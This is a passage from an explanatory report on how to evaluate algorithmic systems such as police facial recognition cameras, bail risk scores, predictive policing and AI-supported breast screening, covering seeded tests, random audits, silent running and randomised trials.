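The National Physical Laboratory gave the software good photographs, taken with a high-quality camera in even lighting on the same day the recruits walked past the police cameras. Police watchlists often contain older or poorer pictures. The laboratory also asked recruits not to look down at their phones as they approached, because it wanted to test the software on faces the cameras could see. The Cambridge study was designed to reproduce real deployment conditions, and it examined the effect of partly hidden faces.

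Weather and equipment may have mattered too. The laboratory's footage came from bright days in July and August, while the actors in Chelmsford walked past different cameras in February. The laboratory's own results varied with conditions, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. The gap between the two tests is much larger, so ordinary variation between summer days is not enough to explain it.

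The software may also have changed. Essex Police received the laboratory's report three months after the Cambridge one, and the supplier says it has improved the algorithm since the Cambridge results. Testers could separate the causes by running the Chelmsford footage through the version the laboratory used, with the same watchlist photographs. The software version would explain the difference if the rate rose to nearly 90%, and the cameras, the pictures or the way people walked would explain it if the rate stayed near 50%.

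An earlier check by the police suggests that the lower figure is realistic. In October 2024, officers in Southend stopped someone after a false alert, and the force later reran the day's footage at several thresholds. The live system had produced five alerts, four of them correct. Jennings reports that at a threshold of 40, the software picked out four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist, although staff could not be certain. If they were, the live system had recognised at most half of the watchlist members who passed, since others might have scored below 40.

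Rerunning footage at a looser threshold is an easy way to find some of the misses, and Essex Police can do it because they keep video for up to 31 days. But it intrudes further on privacy, because the force scans everyone in the crowd a second time.

Mistaken matches also differed between the laboratory and the street, but here the street had the better result. The laboratory estimate was about one false alert per 57,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,800. At that rate, the 2.6 million faces in Jennings's figures should have produced about 50 false alerts, but the force recorded four. The laboratory estimate is uncertain because it comes from seven false alerts involving only three people, none of them white, while most people in Essex are white. Poor views of faces could also have lowered the scores of both correct and incorrect matches, which would reduce false alerts but increase misses.

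### Differences between groups

In the Cambridge test, the software recognised men more often than women and Black people more often than white people. Jennings puts the racial difference at about ten more correct identifications per 100 people. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report Bland's explanation that an offender who walks past the cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black.

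The laboratory found a smaller difference, with rates of 90.8% for Black recruits and 87.6% for white recruits, and did not consider it statistically significant. Its standard errors are compatible with anything from a slightly higher rate for white recruits to a rate about seven points higher for Black recruits. The weather or the location also affects the comparison, because more Black recruits attended on the day at Piccadilly Circus when the software did best.

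People disagree about whether it is unfair for cameras to find wanted people of one race more often than those of another when every identification is correct. A victim would want the police to find the offender regardless of race. But if two people are equally wanted and the cameras find one of them more often because of race, the law is enforced more heavily against that person.

Mistaken matches are easier to judge because they affect people who are not on the list. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the Cambridge report's finding that four of the six false identifications involved Black people, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations. If the errors were independent and race made no difference, four or more out of six would occur about 3% of the time. But the software can mistake the same person repeatedly, as it did in the laboratory,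 in which case six errors are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. The Cambridge report called the finding suggestive, not conclusive.

Lowering the threshold could narrow the gap in correct identifications, since the software would identify more of the people it now misses, but the laboratory found that it could widen the gap in wrong matches. At a threshold of 50 and with a list of 180,000 photographs, the software wrongly matched Black women on 2.7% of their walks and white people on none. With a list of 1,800, close to the size Essex uses, the expected rate for Black women falls to about 0.03%, which the laboratory considered acceptable.

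### The pause and the return

Essex Police stopped using the cameras on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. One came from a tiny, low-quality watchlist picture. Another scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third, for a missing child whose watchlist picture was a side view, scored 75.46, so no reasonable increase in the threshold would have prevented it.

Jennings links the pause to both these alerts and the Cambridge results. The force gave the press only the second reason. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* quotes the force as saying it had paused deployments because of "potential bias" while it worked with the supplier. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the data protection regulator published an audit.

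While the cameras were off, Essex Police examined the outcomes of their earlier deployments and say they found no sign of a disparity between groups after an alert, a stop or an arrest. This is useful for judging how officers behaved, but it can't address the Cambridge finding, which concerned who triggers an alert. If the software misses more white people than Black people, the people it misses don't appear in the outcome data. The quarterly reviews the force has since introduced will have the same limitation, because they start from alerts.

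The force kept the threshold at 55 on the advice of Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser. Using the laboratory's results, Taylor calculated that lowering it to 51 would raise correct identifications by 1.7 percentage points and false alarms by 0.23 points. He doubted that this was worthwhile. The false-alarm figure appears to come from the list of 180,000 photographs. Essex's lists hold about 2,200, so the increase there would be closer to 0.003 points, or one more false alarm per 35,000 faces.

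Taylor's conclusion may still hold after this correction. The 16 recent deployments that Essex Police list on their website averaged about 17,600 faces and nine alerts. On those figures, the lower threshold would add a false alert every two deployments and a correct one every six. But this estimate assumes that the software already finds 89% of its targets. If it misses half of them, as it did in Chelmsford, many may score just below 55, and a small reduction could find far more than 1.7%. The Cambridge researchers recommended a lower threshold.

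Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement of 57 arrests and no false matches among 353,000 faces. The force's website lists one deployment with one incorrect intervention but no incorrect alerts, perhaps because officers stopped the wrong person after a correct alert.

By then the supplier had changed the software, and the force had added new lenses and begun rejecting small watchlist pictures. The software now looks for a match only once a face in the crowd is 60 pixels across, instead of 50. These changes should reduce false alerts, but the higher pixel threshold could make the system miss people who are in view only briefly. Neither 50.7% nor 89% necessarily describes the system now on the street, and the police would need to send actors past it again to find out.

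### What else the Cambridge researchers studied

The Cambridge report covered two other subjects, the composition of watchlists and the effect of the cameras on crime. Essex Police don't routinely record the ethnicity of the people on their lists, so their data can't show whether one group is over-represented. Any imbalance in the list multiplies an imbalance in recognition. Suppose members of one group are twice as likely to be on the list, and the software recognises 55% of them and 45% of everyone else. A member of that group who walks past is then about 2.4 times as likely as someone outside it to trigger a correct alert.

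Big Brother Watch say that the Cambridge research found no noticeable impact on crime during or after deployments. The group campaigns against the cameras, but the finding is plausible because a van that spends a few hours in a town centre has little time to affect the crime figures. Such short deployments would also make a modest effect hard to detect, and the police could still be catching people they would otherwise have missed.

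### False threats in real luggage

Airports have used seeded cases since the 1990s. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that it was a test, and if not, it records a miss. This lets an airport test each screener many times a month without waiting for a real weapon to appear.

The test images may also change how well screeners perform. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. People who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. Adding false threats makes threats appear more often, which may keep screeners alert, but the measured rate then applies only while the tests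 continue.

Screeners can also learn to recognise the test images, especially if the same guns keep appearing or the edges look artificial. The airport then measures how well they recognise test images. New pictures help, and so do undercover testers carrying real objects, who test the whole checkpoint and not only the X-ray screen. In 2015 ABC News reported that testers had got banned items past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

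Similar problems arise with actors. If officers know a test is under way, they may watch the screen more closely or treat any alert as part of the test. The testers can keep the schedule secret, but then someone has to make sure officers don't handcuff an actor.

Actors also don't behave like people who are avoiding arrest. A wanted man may wear a cap, look at the ground or walk close behind somebody taller. Testers can ask some actors to do the same and report those actors' results separately, though they must guess how many real suspects take such precautions. If a suspect sees the van and takes another street, the software hasn't missed him, because he never passed the camera.

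Testers learn less from repeated walks by one actor than from the same number of walks by different people, because some faces are consistently easier to match. The laboratory's standard error of 0.9 percentage points implies that its nearly 4,000 walks gave only as much precision as about 1,200 walks by separate people. For a given budget, hiring more actors is usually better than asking each one to do more walks.

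Seeded cases can work for systems without cameras. Before Michigan let its computer accuse people of unemployment fraud, officials could have given it 100 claims from people they knew to be honest, including some who were paid every two weeks and some who had lost a job halfway through a quarter. Any accusation would have been an obvious mistake. But officials tend to test the situations they have already thought of.

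### Checking cases at random

Tax authorities have a different way to find what their software misses. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) directs most of its audits at returns that look suspicious, but it also audits a random sample, as it has in various forms since the 1960s. Although the random audits bring in less money than the targeted ones, the agency uses them to learn how much people cheat on returns that look normal and to improve the scores that guide the targeted audits.

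Suppose a tax office receives 10,000 returns. Its software flags 1,000, and staff audit all of them. They also audit 300 chosen at random from the other 9,000.

| | Returns | Audited | Found to be wrong | Each represents | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 300 | 60 | 30 | 1,800 |

The auditors found 760 incorrect returns, and the software had flagged 700 of them, or 92%. But an unflagged return had only a one in 30 chance of being audited, so each incorrect one that they found stands for about 30. The software therefore caught roughly 700 of 2,500, or 28%. In general:

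estimated number of targets = sum of 1/pᵢ over the targets found

Here pᵢ is the chance that staff would check case i. This resembles the formal correction for verification bias, but the office chose which cases to check by lottery, so it does not have to assume anything about why it checked those cases.

The chances of being sampled need not be equal, as long as the office knows them and none is zero. Meta, for example, samples views of posts, so a post that a million people see is far more likely to enter the sample than one that ten people see. That suits its measure of prevalence, but to estimate how many posts break the rules, Meta would have to divide each sampled post's weight by its number of views.

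Random audits can also expose unfairness in targeted ones. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The targeted audits alone could not show whether Black taxpayers had made more errors. The researchers used random audits to estimate underpaid tax across the population, and found that auditing the returns with the most underpaid tax would not have produced this disparity.

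An audit doesn't always reveal the correct answer. If someone was paid in cash and kept no records, the auditor may find nothing. For one of its random audit programmes, the IRS estimated that auditors missed more than two dollars of unreported income for every dollar they found without help from employers' or banks' records.

Random audits also burden people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. This helped provoke opposition in Congress, and in 1995 the IRS cancelled a large round of these audits. In a later programme, the IRS tried to be less intrusive by using information it already held and asking about only part of some returns.

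### When targets are rare

Random checks work well for tax because mistakes are common. They are much less practical when there are few targets to find.

Suppose a benefits office has 100,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software flags 1,000 claims, including 60 of the fraudulent ones, so the true positive rate is 60%. Investigators check every flagged claim and a random 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged claims, so each unflagged claim they check represents 49.5 unflagged claims.

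| Frauds found among the 2,000 | Chance of this result | Estimated true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 55% |
| 2 | 14% | 38% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 29% or less |

The most likely result is that the software looks perfect. To get a useful estimate, the office would have to check about 40,000 unflagged claims, which would typically turn up 16 frauds. Even then, the estimate of the true positive rate could easily be anywhere from 52% to 71%.

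The office can do better by checking a larger share of the claims that came close to being flagged. Say 4,000 claims scored just below the threshold and contain 30 of the 40 missed frauds, while the remaining 95,000 contain ten. Investigators check 2,000 of the near misses and 1,000 of the rest. They will find about 15 frauds among the near misses, and because they checked half of that group, they can estimate that it contains about 30. This estimate is fairly precise for only 3,000 checks, and the office can use it to predict how many more frauds it would catch by lowering the threshold.

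The sample of low-scoring claims still makes the estimate unreliable. Nine times out of ten, investigators will find no fraud among the 1,000 they check, and the estimated true positive rate will be about 67%. One time in ten they will find a fraud, which is weighted to represent 95 claims, and the estimate will drop to about 32%. The weighting is correct on average over many repetitions, but the office runs the exercise only once, so it should publish the range of plausible values along with the estimate. Even if investigators find no fraud in the 1,000 checks, there could plausibly be almost 300 frauds among the 95,000 low-scoring claims.

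Random checks would be even worse for a street camera. In the earlier example of a crowd of 100,000 with 100 people on the watchlist, the tight threshold missed 30. Police would have to identify more than 3,000 people at random, on average, to find one of those 30. Few people would accept being stopped for this, and hiring actors is cheaper.

### Running the system silently

An organisation can also have a system score real cases but hide the scores from everyone who makes decisions. Engineers often call this shadow mode. Staff carry on as before, and evaluators later compare the scores with what happened.

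Testing on cases with known answers is particularly useful in hospitals, where acting on a warning can prevent the event it predicted. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate under normal care. The software flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. Once doctors can see the warnings, they prevent 20 of those 40 from deteriorating.

| | Silent | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 50 | 30 |
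| Of these, flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Apparent true positive rate | 80% | 67% |
| Warnings that come true | 40% | 20% |

The software predicts equally well in both columns. The silent figures measure how well it predicts, but the live figures also depend on how successfully the doctors treat patients.

The hospital had a reason to withhold the warnings during the silent period, even though they might have saved the 20 patients who deteriorated. It didn't yet know whether the warnings were any good, and bad ones could have distracted doctors from sicker patients. It can limit the harm by fixing the length of the test in advance and having someone outside the treatment team look at the results as they arrive. A silent test can't show whether doctors would notice the warnings or know what to do about them, so a good result is a reason to try the system but doesn't prove that it helps.

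Even with the scores hidden, evaluators need a way to learn the right answers. In a hospital, the patient's condition usually becomes clear whether or not the software gave a warning. In a benefits office, though, investigators would keep opening the files they already found suspicious, and if nobody opened a claim the software flagged, the office wouldn't know whether it was fraudulent. The office would also have to investigate a random sample of files, using investigators who don't know which ones the software flagged.

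A facial recognition camera running silently has a similar problem, because nobody stops the people it picks out to check who they are. The National Physical Laboratory solved this by combining silent running with seeded cases. It had recruits whose identities it knew walk past the camera. Their photographs were not on the watchlist police were using at the time, so officers received no alerts about them. Because the laboratory already had the footage and knew who the recruits were, it could later test a second company's product on the same faces in the same light.

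## How can one find out what would have happened without the system?

A system can make accurate predictions without improving outcomes. Schools in Wisconsin use software that warns them which pupils are likely to drop out. In 2023 Juan Perdomo and colleagues examined nearly ten years of its records and found that it ranked pupils by risk accurately, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect on how many pupils graduated. A warning alone doesn't help a pupil learn, and teachers may already have known who was struggling.

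Staff can also ignore good advice. Liu and colleagues cite a trial that randomly gave employment caseworkers a tool for choosing the best programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely disregarded it. They also cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The students got advice as well as predictions, so the trial can't show how much the predictions contributed.

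To measure a system's effect, evaluators have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so evaluators need a comparison group of similar people whom the system did not affect. The most reliable way to get one is to choose at random who is exposed to the system.

### Withholding alerts at random

A withheld alert is one that the system produces but nobody acts on, by design. Suppose a police camera recognises 400 people wanted by the courts. A computer sends a random 200 of the alerts to officers and stores the rest unseen. Within three months, police have arrested 180 people from the first group, mostly on the spot, and 80 from the second through ordinary work such as visiting their homes.

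Simply counting arrests would attribute 180 to the camera. The comparison puts the number it caused at about 100, because police would have caught roughly 80 of those people within three months anyway. Chance could plausibly move that estimate to anywhere between 84 and 116.

This design measures the effect of acting on alerts at the current threshold. It can't show how many wanted people the software missed, or whether the cameras scare offenders away, because both groups walked past the same cameras.

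A force could get a flattering result by choosing a convenient outcome. If it counted only arrests made on the day of the alert, the result would be close to 180 against zero, which would show little more than that officers respond to alerts. Staff could also override the lottery for people who looked easy to arrest. To prevent this, someone outside the force should run the lottery, and evaluators should compare the groups exactly as the lottery drew them, including people whose alerts officers ignored.

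### A risk score for bail hearings

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a lottery like this in its courts. When police arrest someone, a court official called a commissioner decides whether to release the person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment is a formula that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released person will miss court or commit a new crime. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners saw its scores and a recommendation in a random half of hearings.

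As with rejected loan applicants, nobody knows what the people who had to pay bail would have done if they had been released without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a lottery avoids much of this problem. An invented example with 1,000 hearings in each group illustrates how.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
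| Released without bail, new crime | 140 | 120 |
| Released without bail, no new crime | 560 | 580 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 300 |

With the score, commissioners wrongly release 20 fewer people. Because a lottery formed the groups, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If 20 more of them go free without bail, 20 fewer must have faced bail unnecessarily. The score therefore prevents 40 mistakes per 1,000 hearings, even though nobody knows how many of the 300 would have committed a crime.

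This works only if the score affects people's behaviour solely through the commissioner's decision. A defendant who is told about a high risk score might act differently because of it, whatever the commissioner decides. Commissioners might also learn from the scores and use what they learned in hearings where they don't see one, which would make the score look less useful than it is.

The real results were less encouraging than the example. In the first 1,891 cases, analyzed in the paper's 2024 version, commissioners agreed with the formula 76% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 70% when they didn't. They demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, and they made no fewer mistakes with the score. Following the formula automatically would have been worse, because it recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, including for more people who didn't need it.

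Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) give the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people whom the formula rated five out of six for risk of new crime, commissioners released 45% without bail when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. However, 28% of all defendants in the group with scores committed new crimes, compared with 27% in the other group. There was also no significant difference in missed court dates, time in jail or racial fairness. Looking only at the release decisions would have made the tool seem to work.

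Two things may explain why the risk scores had little effect in Dane County. The scores didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well, and bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If bail changed so few people's behaviour, even a perfect prediction could have achieved little. The county's result is fairly typical. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of such tools, finds that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

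### Comparing cases near the threshold

An organisation unwilling to withhold its strongest alerts can experiment with its weakest ones. For example, a benefits office that investigates claims scoring 70 or more could have a computer randomly set the threshold for each new claim at 65 or 70. Investigators would still open every claim scoring 70 or more and none scoring below 65, so the random threshold would affect only the claims in between.

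Suppose 2,000 claims fall in that range. Investigators open 1,000 of them and find 60 frauds. Among the 1,000 they leave alone, routine checks catch 20 frauds within a year. The marginal hit rate is 6%, but each 100 extra investigations find only four frauds that the office would not have found anyway. The office needs this second figure to decide whether to lower the threshold to 65, but it is very weak evidence about the value of alerts above 70.

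An official could misuse this design by testing a range in which the system does well and then presenting the result as true of the whole system. If the threshold changed daily instead of claim by claim, staff who knew the day's setting could also misuse the design by holding certain claims until the next day.

Evaluators can sometimes estimate a system's effect without random assignment. If the threshold for an alert is 70, claims that score 69.9 and 70.1 are almost identical, but only the second triggers an alert. If later outcomes change gradually with the score and then jump at 70, the alert probably caused the jump. Economists call this method regression discontinuity, and Perdomo and colleagues used it in Wisconsin to compare pupils on either side of the threshold for a high-risk label.

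The method fails if staff can move cases across the line. A caseworker who knows that a score of 70 brings extra help might re-enter a family's details until the score reaches 70, and the families just above the line would then differ from those just below. An unusually large number of scores at 70 or 71 would be a warning sign. The evaluator also needs the scores of cases that produced no alert, so the method can't be used for London's cameras, which delete those scores.

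### Choosing places and days by lottery

None of these designs measures deterrence, because the system is running for everybody. To measure its total effect, evaluators have to switch it on and off in randomly chosen places or periods. The police in Croydon instead compared crime with the previous year's.

Los Angeles police took part in a randomized trial of predictive policing between 2011 and 2013 (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015, *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*). For each shift, a crime analyst and a forecasting algorithm each marked 20 squares, 150 metres across, where they expected burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Patrol officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random, for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 test days across three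 police divisions.

The algorithm forecast crime better than the analyst did. In one division, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of the crimes on days when officers weren't using its map, while the analyst's squares contained 2.1% on days when officers weren't using the analyst's map. In Maidstone, England, where police used neither set of forecasts, the figures were 9.8% for the algorithm and 6.8% for the analyst.

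Whether better forecasts reduced crime is another matter. The published totals give these averages.

| Los Angeles division | Crimes per day, algorithm's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Overall, crime was about 1% lower on the algorithm's days, a difference that chance could easily produce. Mohler and colleagues nevertheless reported a 7.4% reduction, which they calculated by relating each day's crime to the time officers spent in the marked squares. Each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime on the algorithm's days and about half a crime fewer on the analyst's days, though chance could explain the analyst's result.

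The lottery determined which maps officers used, but not how long they spent patrolling the marked squares. Officers visited the squares when they had time to spare, and they had less of it on days with many burglaries. Crime could therefore be lower on days with more patrolling even if the patrols prevented nothing. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, presents the 7.4% as an improvement over the analyst's patrols, but the researchers compared the algorithm's patrols with an estimate for days with no such patrols.

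Two of the researchers had founded PredPol, a company that sold such forecasts, and three others advised it, as the paper discloses. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020.

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a trial of crime forecasting that covered six districts, according to The Journalist's Resource. Each month they identified small areas at risk of property crime and sent special units there. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) says that an evaluation by the research organisation RAND found no statistical evidence of a fall in crime.

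Six districts are too few to show much about whether a system reduces crime. If a lottery assigns the system to three of them, those three will have the largest falls in crime one time in 20 even if the system has no effect. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* advises future researchers to have both groups use the same tactics and put in the same effort. Otherwise a police chief could send more officers to the districts with the system and credit the system with what the extra officers achieved.

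### Measuring the yield on wrong targets

A police force that wants to know how much a looser threshold would inflate its arrests needs the yield on wrong targets. The practical way to estimate it is to collect all the stops that followed alerts later found to be false and count how many ended in an arrest. If officers made 20 arrests in 400 such stops, the yield is 5%. The standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.011

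or about one percentage point, so the true figure probably lies between 3% and 7%.

London made only six such stops in a year, and none led to an arrest. That is compatible with an arrest rate anywhere from zero to about 39%, and at this pace the force would need more than 60 years to reach 400 stops. Several forces could pool their records, though a result from one town may not hold in another.

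The estimate also depends on someone noticing that the alert was false. If officers find a knife on a man and never check whether he is the person on the watchlist, his arrest will look like a success for the software and be left out of the calculation. A reviewer who doesn't know how each stop ended should therefore check every match afterwards. Even then, the estimate covers only mistakes made at the current threshold. With a looser threshold, the faces would match less closely, and officers might let more people go without a search.

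Stopping people at random would give a less biased estimate of how often an arbitrary stop leads to an arrest, but it would be illegal in many places. Officers in England and Wales usually need reasonable grounds for suspicion to search someone, except under powers such as section 60, and the US Constitution generally requires suspicion too.

Arbitrary stops can produce many arrests. In 1998 police in Indianapolis set up roadblocks to look for drugs and stopped drivers without any reason to suspect them. The US Supreme Court ruled against the roadblocks in 2000. Police stopped 1,161 vehicles and made 104 arrests, a rate of 9%, and 49 of the arrests had nothing to do with drugs. The rate may be lower on a shopping street, because drivers can break laws that pedestrians can't.

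Even where the law allows random stops, they are hard to justify as research. Medical researchers normally ask for consent, but a person stopped by the police can't decline to take part. Some would be humiliated, and some would be arrested for minor offences that nobody would otherwise have discovered.

### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, measured one outcome that depends heavily on the threshold and another that a looser threshold can't inflate. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to a system in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and highlighted suspicious areas.

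*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

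| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (from published rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI support raised the number of cancers found by 29%. The share of recalled women who had cancer also rose, from 26% to 30%. A lower threshold for recall would normally reduce that share, so the increase in cancers found wasn't simply the result of recalling more women.

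But some tumours grow so slowly that they would never make a woman ill. Finding one adds to the number of cancers found, but exposes her to treatment she doesn't need. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the standard group. About half of the increase was in the more dangerous high-grade kind, so many of the extra findings may well have been useful.

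Interval cancers are a better test because finding harmless tumours can't reduce their number. The number falls only if screening catches cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next appointment. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so it was 12% lower with AI. However, the results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

The researchers set out to show that AI was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and they succeeded, but they did not show that it was better. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) says that AI achieved a 12% reduction, while the expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* more accurately calls the reduction nonsignificant.

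The share of cancers found at screening improved significantly, but this share rises when screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers don't fall. If AI had raised the number found at screening from 262 to 338 and left interval cancers at 93, the share would still have risen to 78%. That rise is about two-thirds of the observed improvement.

Doctors found 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Some of the difference may be chance. Some may be cancers that women in the standard group still have and that a later screening will find, and some may be tumours that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help distinguish these explanations, but the published results cover only two years, one country and one AI system.

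AI support can be worth having even if it prevents no deaths. Radiologists carried out 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. Doing equally well with far less work benefits a hospital that is short of radiologists.

Non-randomised studies may overstate the benefit of AI. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combine earlier studies and find that screening with AI detected 22% more cancers in the non-randomised ones, compared with 13% more in a group of three that were randomised or had each mammogram read both with and without AI. They suspect that other differences between the groups of women explain the gap. The evidence for this is thin, since the true increase in the group of three could easily be zero or 50%, and MASAI, a randomised trial, found 29% on its own.

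### Outcomes the system can't produce

Interval cancers are useful because a doctor diagnoses them later, for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI. Evaluators of other systems can look for outcomes that are also found independently of the system.

Victim surveys, which helped to expose unrecorded crime in England and Wales, are one source, but they need many respondents. If 5% of residents are victims in a normal year and cameras reduce that by a tenth, researchers would have to survey about 28,000 people in areas with cameras and another 28,000 in areas without them to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Police forces are unlikely to pay for a survey that large to evaluate a camera van.

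Deaths are hard to hide, but they are rare. In a city with about 100 murders a year, the total can easily rise or fall by ten through chance alone, so a 10% drop after the police buy a new system is weak evidence that it worked.

A later diagnosis can also show the value of alerts that nobody saw. In Birmingham, England, a screening service ran AI silently alongside its usual readers for eight months. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer. If the software alone flagged a woman, a later cancer diagnosis would suggest that it had been right, while years of good health would mean that it was probably wrong or had found something harmless.

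When no such outcome exists, evaluators can ask people to judge the cases without knowing which ones the system flagged. A benefits office could take 300 flagged claims and 300 unflagged ones, remove the scores, shuffle the files and have two investigators judge each claim independently.

Removing the score from a file may not hide whether the software flagged the claim. A letter asking the claimant for bank statements would reveal the flag, and any statements sent in reply would be evidence that unflagged files lack. The office should therefore copy every file as it stood before any alert, then have investigators make the same enquiries about each claimant. Afterwards it can ask them to guess which claims the software had flagged. If they guess correctly far more often than their own verdicts on the claims would explain, something in the files must have revealed the flags.

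### When withholding an alert could hurt someone

These experiments may lead to someone being harmed. If a camera recognises a man wanted for rape and a computer randomly withholds the alert, he may attack another woman. Better statistics wouldn't justify that risk, so a police force should exclude such cases from randomisation and accept that the results won't apply to them.

The objection is weaker for less serious cases. Many organisations receive more alerts than their staff can investigate. If a benefits office receives 1,000 alerts and can investigate 600, it has to ignore 400, and choosing some of those by lottery harms nobody who would otherwise have been protected. A police force with a few camera vans has to leave most streets without one every day, so it could list suitable streets and choose among them by lottery.

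An organisation can also use a lottery to issue alerts for some cases that score just below its current threshold. This only adds alerts, so nobody loses one they would have had. But the extra alerts expose more people to mistaken stops or investigations, which moves the risk to different people.

These safer designs need more data. In the example of the 400 wanted people, acting on an alert raised the chance of arrest within three months from 40% to 90%. An experiment with fewer than 20 alerts in each group would probably detect an effect that large. If only one in five alerts near the threshold is correct, and mistaken ones never lead to arrests, acting on an alert raises the chance of arrest from 8% to 18%, and the police would need nearly 200 alerts in each group. Collecting them would also take longer, since the experiment uses only a narrow range of scores.

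Randomising by place and time needs even more data. To have a good chance of detecting a 10% fall in crime, a force would need to record about 1,600 crimes on days with cameras and 1,600 on days without. In a town centre with five crimes a day, that takes 640 days, and longer if crime comes in bursts. If the cameras' effect lasts into the following day, the force should also leave gaps between the two kinds of day, as Mohler and colleagues suggest for patrols, which lengthens the trial further.

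An evaluator can compromise by withholding a smaller share of alerts. Withholding one in ten of 556 alerts gives about the same precision as withholding half of 200. The experiment takes nearly three times as long, but the number of withheld alerts falls from 100 to 56.

An organisation can also act before a long experiment produces its results. Dane County's lottery ran for two and a half years, and the researchers then had to wait two more to see what defendants did. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that commissioners would receive the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. Four years after that date, the final report found that the score had made no difference to crime.

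## Who should control the settings and keep the records?

A police force can design a careful evaluation and still get a flattering result if the people who take credit for good results can change the threshold, the watchlist or the definition of success partway through. Companies guard against a similar problem by not letting one employee both approve payments and keep the accounts. Such safeguards would make it hard to inflate an AI system's results unnoticed, and England and Wales have tried some of them on crime records.

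### Deciding in advance

Before switching the system on, the force should write down the threshold, the rules for putting people on the watchlist, the outcome it will count and the date the evaluation ends. It should then give a copy to somebody outside the force. This stops officials from choosing a definition of success after they have seen the results.

Suppose a camera has no effect on anything, and an official compares five unrelated outcomes before and after its arrival. Each has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant change through luck. The chance that at least one will show such a change is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and with ten outcomes it is 40%. The official could truthfully report only the outcome that changed.

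The plan can allow for exceptions. In Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, Lindsey Chiswick suggests that police could use a lower threshold during an emergency such as a terrorist attack. A force could agree beforehand who may declare an emergency, and report those deployments separately. These rules would let officers lower the threshold to search for an attacker, but would stop anyone from using an emergency to improve the ordinary figures.

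### Logging every change

The log should record the old setting, the new one, the time, the reason and the name of the person who made the change. That person must not be able to edit the log, and someone else must read it. Washington's police logged every edit to their crime reports but assigned nobody to review the edits.

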